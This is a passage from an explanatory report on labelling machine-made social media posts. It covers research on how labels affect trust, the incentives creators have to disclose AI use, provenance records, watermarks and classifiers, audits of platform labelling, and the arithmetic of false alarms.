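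People's reactions to machine-generated posts also seem to depend on what they wanted from the post. They seem to rate these posts down most when they hoped to hear from a person, less when they wanted information, and perhaps not at all when they wanted a summary of many reviews. An average across all posts therefore hides large differences, and a platform that hosts mostly personal videos should expect bigger losses from labels than one that hosts mostly product advice.

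Much of the evidence is also old for such a fast-changing subject. The experiments with misleading images date from 2023, and the British and American experiments with text date from mid-2024, when many people had barely heard of generative AI. Greater familiarity may have reduced the penalty since then, as the British results suggest, but annoyance at the number of low-effort AI posts may have increased it.

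The last difference between experiments and real feeds is whether people see the label. In an experiment they nearly always have time to read it, which may partly explain why the loss on TikTok was so much smaller than the one in Copenhagen. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that platforms know how design affects behaviour and make many AI labels easy to overlook. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would put its labels directly below the player on ordinary videos and over the picture on Shorts, its short videos. Comparing likes before and after that change would show how much of the gap between experiments and real feeds comes from labels that people don't notice.

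## What labels do to unlabelled posts and to honest disclosure

Labels also make unlabelled posts seem more authentic, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Someone who has scrolled past several "AI-generated" tags may assume that an untagged picture came from a camera. That assumption is often wrong, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified, according to *Unspectacular Feed*.

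The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people became slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief for the headlines with warnings.

### How large the effect is

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested the idea on pictures. In April 2025 the researchers showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, most of them political. Six showed genuine news photographs, and six showed images that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. The rest saw labels on three of the six fakes, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone then judged whether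 the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

Both labels lowered ratings of the fakes they appeared on by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The estimated rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations.

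Some of the extra belief was justified. Ratings of genuine photographs rose by 0.024, while ratings of the unlabelled fakes rose by only 0.011, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differ.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when labels do more harm than good. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091 and that every unlabelled fake gains the full 0.019. If the platform labels a share *s* of the fakes, labels reduce belief in fakes overall when

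0.091 × *s* > 0.019 × (1 − *s*)

which is true once *s* exceeds about 17%. A platform that labelled a third of its fakes would come out ahead, though not by much. The estimate assumes that the gain stays the same however many fakes the platform labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues also warn against relying on the ratio alone, since a small rise in belief could matter if millions of people see the same unlabelled fake.

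*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on a larger project, reports an effect in the same direction. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share the labelled posts, even when the claims were true.

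*It Works When It Works* found in its follow-up study that labels on some AI images gave people a reason to think that later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. But the labels also made people more suspicious of images in general, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. This fits the German experiment reasonably well, because the gain for unlabelled fakes there was also too small to distinguish from zero.

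A missing label doesn't seem to persuade everyone that a picture is real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic, and those who did were about 10 percentage points less favourable to the news outlet.

### Whether the effect will grow as labels spread

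The more AI pictures a platform labels, the more a missing label tells a reader. Suppose 30 of every 100 realistic pictures in a feed are AI-made:

| Share of AI pictures that the platform labels | AI pictures left without a label | Chance that an unlabelled picture is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70% |
| 10% | 27 | 72% |
| 50% | 15 | 82% |
| 90% | 3 | 96% |

A sensible reader should trust unlabelled pictures a little more when 10% of AI pictures are labelled, and a lot more when 90% are. As labels spread, each remaining unlabelled fake will therefore probably gain more trust, but far fewer fakes will benefit. The worst case is a platform that labels few AI pictures but makes readers think it labels most of them. This argument rests on arithmetic, because none of these experiments varied the share of labelled posts over a wide range. Pawelczyk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion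 and advise platforms to label as much AI content as they can.

Labelling every AI-generated post would still leave one problem. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts as true or false. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

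Labels helped with the posts they were meant for. The share of correct answers about false claims with AI images rose from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false. They accepted 41% of the true claims, compared with 43% in the group without labels, and both groups accepted 28% of the false ones.

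The result for human-made images matters most for policy, because a real photograph of an old flood, captioned as yesterday's, would never get a process label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may take a missing AI label to mean the claim has been checked, or that looking for AI may distract them from older tricks. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

Explaining the labels may not be enough to fix this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect persists when participants are told how the labelling works. Labelling some real material too is a more promising fix. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some headlines, the extra belief in the unlabelled ones disappeared, and Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. YouTube was already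 showing a similar label in 2025, "Captured with a camera", on videos whose provenance data confirmed it. But many genuine pictures lack provenance data and would not get such a label, and readers might start to doubt them.

### What honesty costs a creator

A platform can label more posts by detecting AI content itself or by persuading creators to declare it. But declaring it has drawbacks for creators. TikTok's label reduced their likes by 7–8%, and trust can fall too.

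Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every one, participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when adverts disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

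Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty" for both AI-assisted and wholly AI-made messages. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, because people expect human effort in certain kinds of work and using AI seems to break that expectation.

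The experiments mostly concerned professional relationships, which differ from social feeds. A client pays for a designer's effort, but someone watching a funny video may not care how long it took to make. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who viewed technology favourably.

People lost even more trust when somebody else exposed the AI use. In theory this favours disclosure, but creators have to decide before they know whether anyone will find out. One designer in the research for *Unspectacular Feed* had not disclosed using generative AI to fit magazine images to a layout. The designer considered the edits minor and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) similarly feared that a simple label would make it look as if they had done no work.

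### When honesty pays

The decision is a gamble, and simple arithmetic shows when it favours honesty. Suppose a creator's post would get 100 likes if nobody knew that she had used AI. Disclosure costs her 7%, which leaves 93. If she hides it and the platform finds out, she loses half and keeps 50. With a chance *q* that the platform catches her, hiding earns her on average

100 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 100 − 50*q*

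Honesty earns more when 93 is greater than 100 − 50*q*, which means that *q* must exceed 7 ÷ 50, or 14%. In general, the break-even chance is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from getting caught:

| Loss if the platform catches her | Disclosure costs 3% | Disclosure costs 7% | Disclosure costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% | Honesty never pays |
| 25% | 12% | 28% | 80% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% | 40% |
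| 100% | 3% | 7% | 20% |

If disclosure reduces a creator's likes by 7% and being caught hiding reduces them by 50%, a creator who would otherwise get 100 likes gets 93 by disclosing. At a 5% detection rate she does better by hiding, with 97.5 likes on average, but at a 30% rate hiding gets her only 85. Creators with the most personal posts have the strongest reason to hide. If one of them expected disclosure to reduce her likes by 46%, in line with the 46-point drop for emotional posts in the Copenhagen experiments, a 50% penalty would make disclosure the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeded 92%.

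A platform with weak detection can compensate with a heavier penalty, but it can't take more from a post than the post earned. If it catches 5% of hidden AI posts, the penalty has to exceed 7% ÷ 0.05, or 140% of a post's likes, so the platform would also have to reduce the reach of the creator's later posts. Meta's restrictions on the profiles of repeat offenders work this way.

Heavier penalties also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose the platform catches 2% of hidden AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. To make disclosure worthwhile, the penalty must be equivalent to losing the likes on 3.5 posts. Genuine creators would then lose an average of 3.5% of their likes to mistakes unless appeals restored them, which is half of what an honest AI user loses by disclosing. Better detection solves this problem only if it catches more AI posts without flagging more genuine ones.

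The arithmetic ignores creators who disclose because they think it is right, and those who hide AI use because they misjudge the odds. It also ignores followers, who may notice AI use even if the platform doesn't. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that exposure reduces trust even without a formal penalty. Timing matters too, because a post that the platform catches after a month has probably already collected most of its likes. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that the threat of exposure can motivate people to follow a disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly.

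### When a disclosure rule suits the platform

A creator can also stop using AI, and the platform can choose its penalty or have no disclosure rule. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) modelled these choices mathematically in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, comparing a platform that labels AI posts using only its own detector with one that also requires creators to disclose AI use.

In the model, a handmade post is worth 1 to viewers and an AI post is worth *v*. Making a post by hand costs *c*, and AI reduces that to a fraction *δ* of *c*. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. Viewers who know a post is AI-made value it at only a fraction *f* of its worth, and *f* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. An animator whose fans enjoy AI films would have a high *f*, and a diarist a low one. The detector is right with probability *β*. A creator caught hiding AI use suffers a further loss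 of esteem, keeping only a fraction *k* of it, and pays a penalty *p*.

| Creator's choice | Expected profit under a disclosure rule |
|---|---|
| Make the post by hand | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*kfv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

Without the rule, creators choose only whether to use AI. If they do, they earn (1 − *r*)[*βfv* + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*, because the detector labels some of their posts but nobody punishes them.

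Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a platform share of 30%, a cost of 0.5 for a handmade post, a detector that is right 60% of the time and a *k* of 0.8. Suppose also that AI halves the cost of a post, that AI posts are as good as handmade ones (so *v* is 1), and that a creator's viewers value a post half as much when they know it is AI-made. With detection alone, she earns 0.20 from a handmade post and 0.24 from an AI post, so she uses AI. Under a disclosure rule with a penalty of 0.11, she would earn 0.10 from an AI post if she disclosed it and 0.15 if she hid it, so she goes back to making posts by hand.

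The platform gains from her decision. Her AI posts were worth 0.7 to viewers on average, because the detector labelled 60% of them, and her handmade posts are worth 1. She had chosen AI because it saved her money, but the platform gets a share of her revenue and none of those savings. A disclosure rule therefore helps the platform by discouraging creators from using AI to cut costs when their audiences dislike it.

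The advantage disappears as AI improves. With the same costs and detector, and the penalty that earns the platform most, the formulas give these results:

| Worth of an AI post (handmade = 1) | Policy | Creators using AI | Posts that are AI-made and unlabelled | Total engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Detection alone | 60% | 24% | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | Disclosure rule | 36% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 1.4 | Detection alone | 90% | 36% | 1.02 |
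| 1.4 | Disclosure rule | 60% | 5% | 1.01 |
| 2.0 | Detection alone | 100% | 40% | 1.40 |
| 2.0 | Disclosure rule | 100% | 31% | 1.31 |

Once an AI post is worth more than about 1.36 handmade ones, the platform earns more with detection alone than with a disclosure rule, because labels make viewers undervalue very good posts. If an AI post is worth two handmade ones, a platform with a disclosure rule earns most by setting the penalty at zero, and about three-quarters of creators then hide their AI use. If an AI post is worth less than about 0.64 of a handmade one, nobody uses AI and the rule makes no difference.

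If AI posts are somewhat better than handmade ones, the platform prefers a disclosure rule only when the cost savings are also moderate. When an AI post is worth 1.2, that means AI saves creators between about 28% and 91% of their costs. With smaller savings, the creators who use AI are mostly those whose audiences accept it, so the platform has little to gain by discouraging them. With larger savings, nearly everyone would use AI under detection alone, and the platform does better by letting viewers enjoy the posts its detector misses.

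Creators as a group lose from a disclosure rule whenever the platform adopts one. In the example where *v* is 1, their total profit falls by about 11% while the platform's revenue rises by about 5%. The rule always increases transparency, which Wu and colleagues measure by how few AI posts appear without a label. So viewers who want to know which posts are AI-made may want a disclosure rule when the platform does not. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that platforms will keep enforcing disclosure voluntarily as AI posts improve.

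The model assumes that wrongly flagged human creators can appeal successfully at no cost, so it leaves out the main harm of strict enforcement. It also assumes that each creator makes only one post, so the platform can't restrict a repeat offender's later posts. Finally, it leaves out the implied authenticity effect. If unlabelled posts seem more authentic when other posts carry labels, a hidden AI post gains a little credibility, and hiding is more profitable than the formulas suggest.

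### Making disclosure cheaper

Reducing what posters lose by disclosing works as well as raising the penalty for hiding. With a 50% penalty, cutting that loss from 7% to 3% lowers the break-even chance of detection from 14% to 6%. Keeping the loss at 7% and raising the penalty to 100% would lower the break-even chance only to 7%, and would double the harm to anyone wrongly flagged.

Labels could deter honest disclosure less if they described what the creator did. Some people in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* said they would disclose AI use if they could explain how limited it was. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a prototype that lets creators mark which parts of an image AI changed and why, and keeps a public record of their disclosures. Such a record could help honest creators build a reputation over time, as ratings do for sellers. The 15 viewers who tried the prototype used the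 records to judge whom to trust, but those who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the image showed.

Detailed disclosure can also backfire. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail. A short label with an explanation one tap away might avoid some of that loss, although Meta's figures suggest very few people would tap it.

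## Whether platforms can tell which posts are machine-made

Labeling and throttling both depend on the platform knowing which posts are machine-made. Platforms have four sources for this: disclosure by the creator, a signed record attached to the file, a watermark in the content, and software that guesses from the content alone.

### The creator's word

The simplest way for a platform to learn whether a post is machine-made is to ask the person uploading it. YouTube asks creators to answer yes or no under a setting called "AI use". According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators must answer yes for a realistic AI video of a tornado heading for a real city, but not for a beauty filter or a voiceover in a clone of their own voice. A man who can no longer speak because of illness could therefore narrate his videos there with a clone of his voice, without a label.

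Creators know things that no software can tell from the finished post, such as whether they generated a street scene or filmed it and removed a lamppost. Asking them also works for text, where the other sources are weak. But dishonest creators will deny using AI, and honest ones may misread the question. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok, and that the platforms had added the rest.

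### Content Credentials

C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), the industry group behind Content Credentials, describes in a public explainer how a file gets its signed record and how others check it:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard records facts about the file, such as when the tool created it, what edits it made and whether AI did the work.
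2. The tool computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different code.
3. The tool signs the record, including the hash, with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. The record usually travels inside the file. A platform that receives the file computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted organisations.

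The last step relies on certificates, in which a recognised authority vouches for the signer. Secure websites use the same technology (C2PA, 2025).

If everything matches, the platform can be almost certain that the named tool signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. A separate field identifies any step an AI system performed, so a valid record from an image generator is very strong evidence of AI use.

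A valid provenance record does not show that a picture is truthful, because a genuine photograph keeps its record even under a false caption. The record may also have gaps, because a program that doesn't support the standard can crop a picture without logging the change.

A missing provenance record shows very little about how a post was made, because adding one is optional and ordinary copying and sharing can remove it. When asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe".

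### The "Made with AI" tag on real photographs

Signals like these caused the complaints about Meta's "Made with AI" tag in 2024. Adobe Photoshop adds one when a photographer uses one of its AI tools, even for minor retouching. The photography site PetaPixel reported that several of these tools triggered the tag on pictures that were at least 99% untouched by AI. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the tag on a basketball picture he had taken on film about 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it.

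Instagram did not tag pictures from generators that added no signal. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash*, this was harder on photographers who used Photoshop than on people who generated whole images with a program like Stable Diffusion.

When Meta renamed its tag to "AI info" in July 2024, it acknowledged that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", but it did not change which pictures got one. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* describes how, in September, Meta moved the label to the post's menu if its systems found that AI had only edited the picture. Wholly generated pictures kept the visible label.

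The signals in the photographs were mostly correct, because AI tools had been used on the files. But Meta treated evidence of any AI use as evidence that AI had made the picture. Its solution also made many labels harder to find. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible without opening the post's description.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can remain even if the attached record is removed. The best-known is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. As a tool generates an image, SynthID makes small changes across the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google gave a detector to journalists and other early testers in 2025, then built it into its Gemini assistant, Chrome and Search.

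OpenAI now uses both signed records and watermarks. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark to images that already carried Content Credentials, and in July it extended the watermark to audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a signed record can hold more information, while a watermark tends to survive more handling.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool produced or altered the content. Failing to find one proves much less, because the content may come from a tool that adds no watermark, or the signal may have been too weak to detect. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives an inconclusive result when it finds no signal.

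Someone could also add an AI signal to a genuine picture to discredit it. Microsoft concluded in an early 2026 research report that no single technology can reliably separate AI content from authentic media, and warned that relying on one method could mislead the public (Campus Technology, *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media*, 2026).

### Classifiers that guess from the content

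Classifiers learn from many examples of human-made and machine-made content. They score each new post, and the platform sets the score at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more machine-made posts but also flags more human ones.

Classifiers need no help from the creator or the AI company, so only they can catch a generated video that has no signal from the company and whose uploader hides its origin. But their scores are estimates, and creators can't check the reasoning behind them. Classifiers can also become less accurate when new generators produce flaws that differ from those in their training examples.

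YouTube introduced automatic detection in May 2026. If a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", YouTube adds a label, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The company has not explained what its systems look for.

When YouTube labels a video as AI-made, it notifies the creator, who can remove a mistaken label by answering no to the question about AI use. Creators can't remove the label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if C2PA metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated, or if staff added the label after a manual review. YouTube's help page states the second exception more broadly, covering any content with C2PA metadata. The narrower version is better because the metadata can also record a small edit to real footage, and Meta mislabeled real photos by relying on metadata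 of this kind.

YouTube makes labels based on strong evidence hard to remove and labels based on guesses easy to remove. This lets honest creators correct wrong guesses, but dishonest creators can remove correct ones just as easily. YouTube can respond by applying the label by hand, and creators who persistently fail to disclose risk losing their videos or their place in the payment programme. A wrong label does an honest creator relatively little harm, because YouTube does not let a label alone affect recommendations or payment.

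### Why text is the hardest case

A signal is harder to hide in a short post than in a picture, because a picture contains millions of pixels and the post may contain only 50 words. Text that somebody types or pastes into a box also arrives without a file that could carry a signed record of its origin. Platforms therefore have to rely on the author's disclosure, a watermark in the choice of words, or classifiers.

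Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, explains how a text watermark works. A language model chooses each word from several reasonable options. The watermark uses a secret key to divide those options into two groups and makes the model favour one group. A single word isn't enough to reveal the pattern, but a detector with the key can find it across 500 or 1,000 words.

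Simple arithmetic shows why length matters so much. Suppose that half the words in ordinary writing fall in the favoured group by chance, and that the watermark raises the share to 60%:

| Length of text | Favoured words expected in human text | Favoured words expected in watermarked text | Chance that human text has at least as many as watermarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 30 | 10% |
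| 200 words | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 500 words | 250 | 300 | about 1 in 200,000 |

In a 500-word article, the pattern is almost conclusive. In a 50-word post, a detector that flagged any post with at least 30 favoured words would wrongly flag one human post in ten and miss nearly half of the watermarked ones. Real systems are more sophisticated, but they also need enough text. United Nations University notes that the EU's code of practice on marking AI content excludes text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Most social media comments are shorter than that.

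AI companies have only recently begun to watermark text, largely because EU law now requires them to mark it. Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID to watermark the output of Claude models launched from 2 August 2026, wherever people use them. OpenAI followed in October for ChatGPT text in the EU, but found in its own tests that editing can weaken the watermark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

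Platforms can't yet check most of these marks themselves. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Anthropic offers its detector to selected users, including businesses that need to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen access.

Text watermarks also have the problem that Meta had with photographs. Anthropic warns that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, since Claude adds the mark even when it proofreads or translates a person's own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could therefore add an AI signature to a press release by using Claude to tidy it. If the nurse translated a long post about her ward with Claude, a detector could find the same kind of mark as on an essay that Claude had made up.

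Classifiers can judge text without a watermark, but early ones made serious mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was from the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so predictable writing looked machine-made. People writing in a second language also tend to rely on common words and simple constructions. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written, but correctly classified nearly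 all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share that the detectors flagged as machine-written fell to about 12%. Second-language writers could therefore make their work less likely to be flagged by having a machine rewrite it.

The best detectors have improved a lot since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. But a detector with a low average error rate can still have a much higher rate for one group, so a platform would need to measure errors on second-language writing separately before relying on any detector to judge the nurse's posts.

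### How often platforms label AI content in tests

The most recent test of platforms' automatic labelling comes from Rijsbosch and colleagues, most of whom work at Maastricht University. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, so they got 17 files. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, using new accounts and the standard settings. After 24 hours they checked which posts carried an automatic label:

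| Platform | Test uploads with a label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

These uploads should have been easy to identify, because 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable AI signal. Yet the platforms labelled only 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files, or 65%. TikTok states in its policy that it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed four files with valid Content Credentials, including both of OpenAI's. Most of these failures therefore came from not reading or acting on existing signals, which platforms could fix without a better detector.

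Instagram and YouTube also each labelled one file from Luma, a video and image generator whose files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. The platforms probably recognised these files from their content.

The researchers then downloaded the posts they could and checked the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. So if someone downloads a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have far fewer signals to check than the first. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a signal of its own label to the downloaded file.

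### How often platforms label deepfakes in real feeds

Test uploads come straight from the AI tool, but posts in a feed may have passed through several apps first. To see what platforms label in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms in late August 2026. They searched for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five linked to AI, such as "deepfake". Researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, with at least two people judging each one.

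The 400 posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The rate on each platform was between 20% and 50%. The 100 posts from the AI-related searches included another 32 deepfakes, which had labels much more often. Creators who mention AI in a caption are probably more willing to disclose it and less likely to have removed a signal. Deepfakes across the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

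The 33% figure rests on 43 posts, so chance alone makes it reasonably consistent with any true rate between about 20% and 48%. The keyword searches also did not produce a random sample of posts on the platforms, and the researchers could not see posts that the platforms had already removed.

The researchers' judgement was another source of error. They counted a post as generated only if they could see clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they could not identify as generated carried a platform's AI label. In the main round of coding, before any discussion, two people agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake.

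The upload test used a few files on a single day, and platforms may treat an empty new account differently from an established one. Its results are therefore only a rough guide to which platform labels best.

### Whether platforms are improving

Earlier audits suggest that automatic labelling has improved, though from a low base. Their methods differ, so the figures are not a strict series:

| Audit | What it checked | Share with a label |
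|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in top search results | About half on TikTok and 23% on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and on Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |

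AI Forensics studied posts that other people had made, some of which their creators had labelled. Its Instagram figure comes from only 13 AI posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that its follow-up on TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. By August 2026, TikTok was adding most of its labels itself.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the first audit with test uploads and found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%.

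In the second audit, in March 2026, every platform did better except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator traced some of the failures to the AI companies. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own generator, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used an older type of metadata, and Instagram recognised some of the resulting images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, the news industry body that maintains that metadata standard.

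In September, Instagram labelled all five test files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used. Five files are too few to measure its success rate, but Instagram would be very unlikely to label all five if it still caught only 14%.

Platforms that label more posts do not necessarily label them more accurately. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube videos with AI-related hashtags. TikTok often left out labels that its own rules required, while YouTube often labelled videos that did not meet its criteria. None of the upload tests could detect unwarranted labels, because the auditors uploaded only AI content. An audit that also posted genuine photographs and videos would show how often platforms label them by mistake.

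### Why small error rates produce many false alarms

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when most posts are human. Suppose a platform carries 100 million posts a day, and its detector catches 90% of machine-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the posts are machine-made, it flags 9 million of them correctly. It also flags 1% of the 90 million human posts, or 900,000. The share of flags that are wrong is

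900,000 ÷ (9,000,000 + 900,000) = 9%

If only 1% of the posts are machine-made, the same detector makes more wrong flags than right ones:

| Machine-made share of posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5 million | 750,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 9 million | 900,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | 52% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its flags are more likely to be correct where AI content is common, such as in searches for AI art, than in a group where neighbours share their own photographs. With a single threshold for the whole platform, a much larger share of the flags in the neighbours' group would be wrong.

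A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more machine-made posts. Suppose the detector catches only 60% of machine-made posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. When 1% of posts are machine-made, about 14% of its flags are wrong, down from 52%. But 400,000 machine-made posts get through each day instead of 100,000, and readers may trust them more because other posts carry labels.

The average error rate also does not show who is wrongly flagged. Suppose one human post in ten comes from somebody writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of these posts and about 0.56% of the others. The average is still 1%, but second-language writers receive half of all the wrong flags. Frequent posters are also likely to be wrongly flagged eventually. At a 1% error rate, someone who posts once a day for a year can expect three or four wrong flags, which matters if the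 platform restricts the profiles of people who are flagged repeatedly.

### How much certainty a label or a demotion needs

The damage from the 900,000 wrong flags in the example would depend on what the platform did with the flagged posts. Suppose each post would otherwise have received 100 likes. If a label reduces likes by 7%, as on TikTok, the posts lose 6.3 million likes in total. If the platform demotes the posts and halves their likes, they lose 45 million.

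Mislabeled posts lose likes, and a false deepfake warning also makes genuine footage less convincing. Labels based on a guess should therefore express doubt. Instagram already uses "Likely made with AI" for some posts, but only in the description.

A platform can reasonably demand more certainty before demoting a post than before labelling it. A valid signed record or a watermark from an image generator comes close to proof of AI use, although the platform must still check whether AI generated the picture or only edited it. A classifier's score is better used to ask the creator about the post before publication, or to add a label the creator can correct. If the platform wants to demote posts on a score alone, it should use a strict threshold and have a person review the doubtful cases.

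Current detection tools are much less adequate for demoting text than for demoting pictures. Most posts are too short for a watermark, and no platform has published its classifier's error rate for second-language writers. A platform that demoted every post that seemed AI-written could easily demote the nurse's translations, and it might miss the fake retired teacher's comments because they are so short.

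## What large volumes of machine-made posts do to feeds

Even a platform that could identify every machine-generated post would need a reason to limit the harmless ones. The usual reason is that they do harm in large numbers, because each one takes a place in the feed that a person's post could have had. Testing that claim requires knowing the machine-made share of uploads, of what feeds show, and of what users spend time on. These shares can differ widely, and people often quote one as if it were another.

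### How much there is

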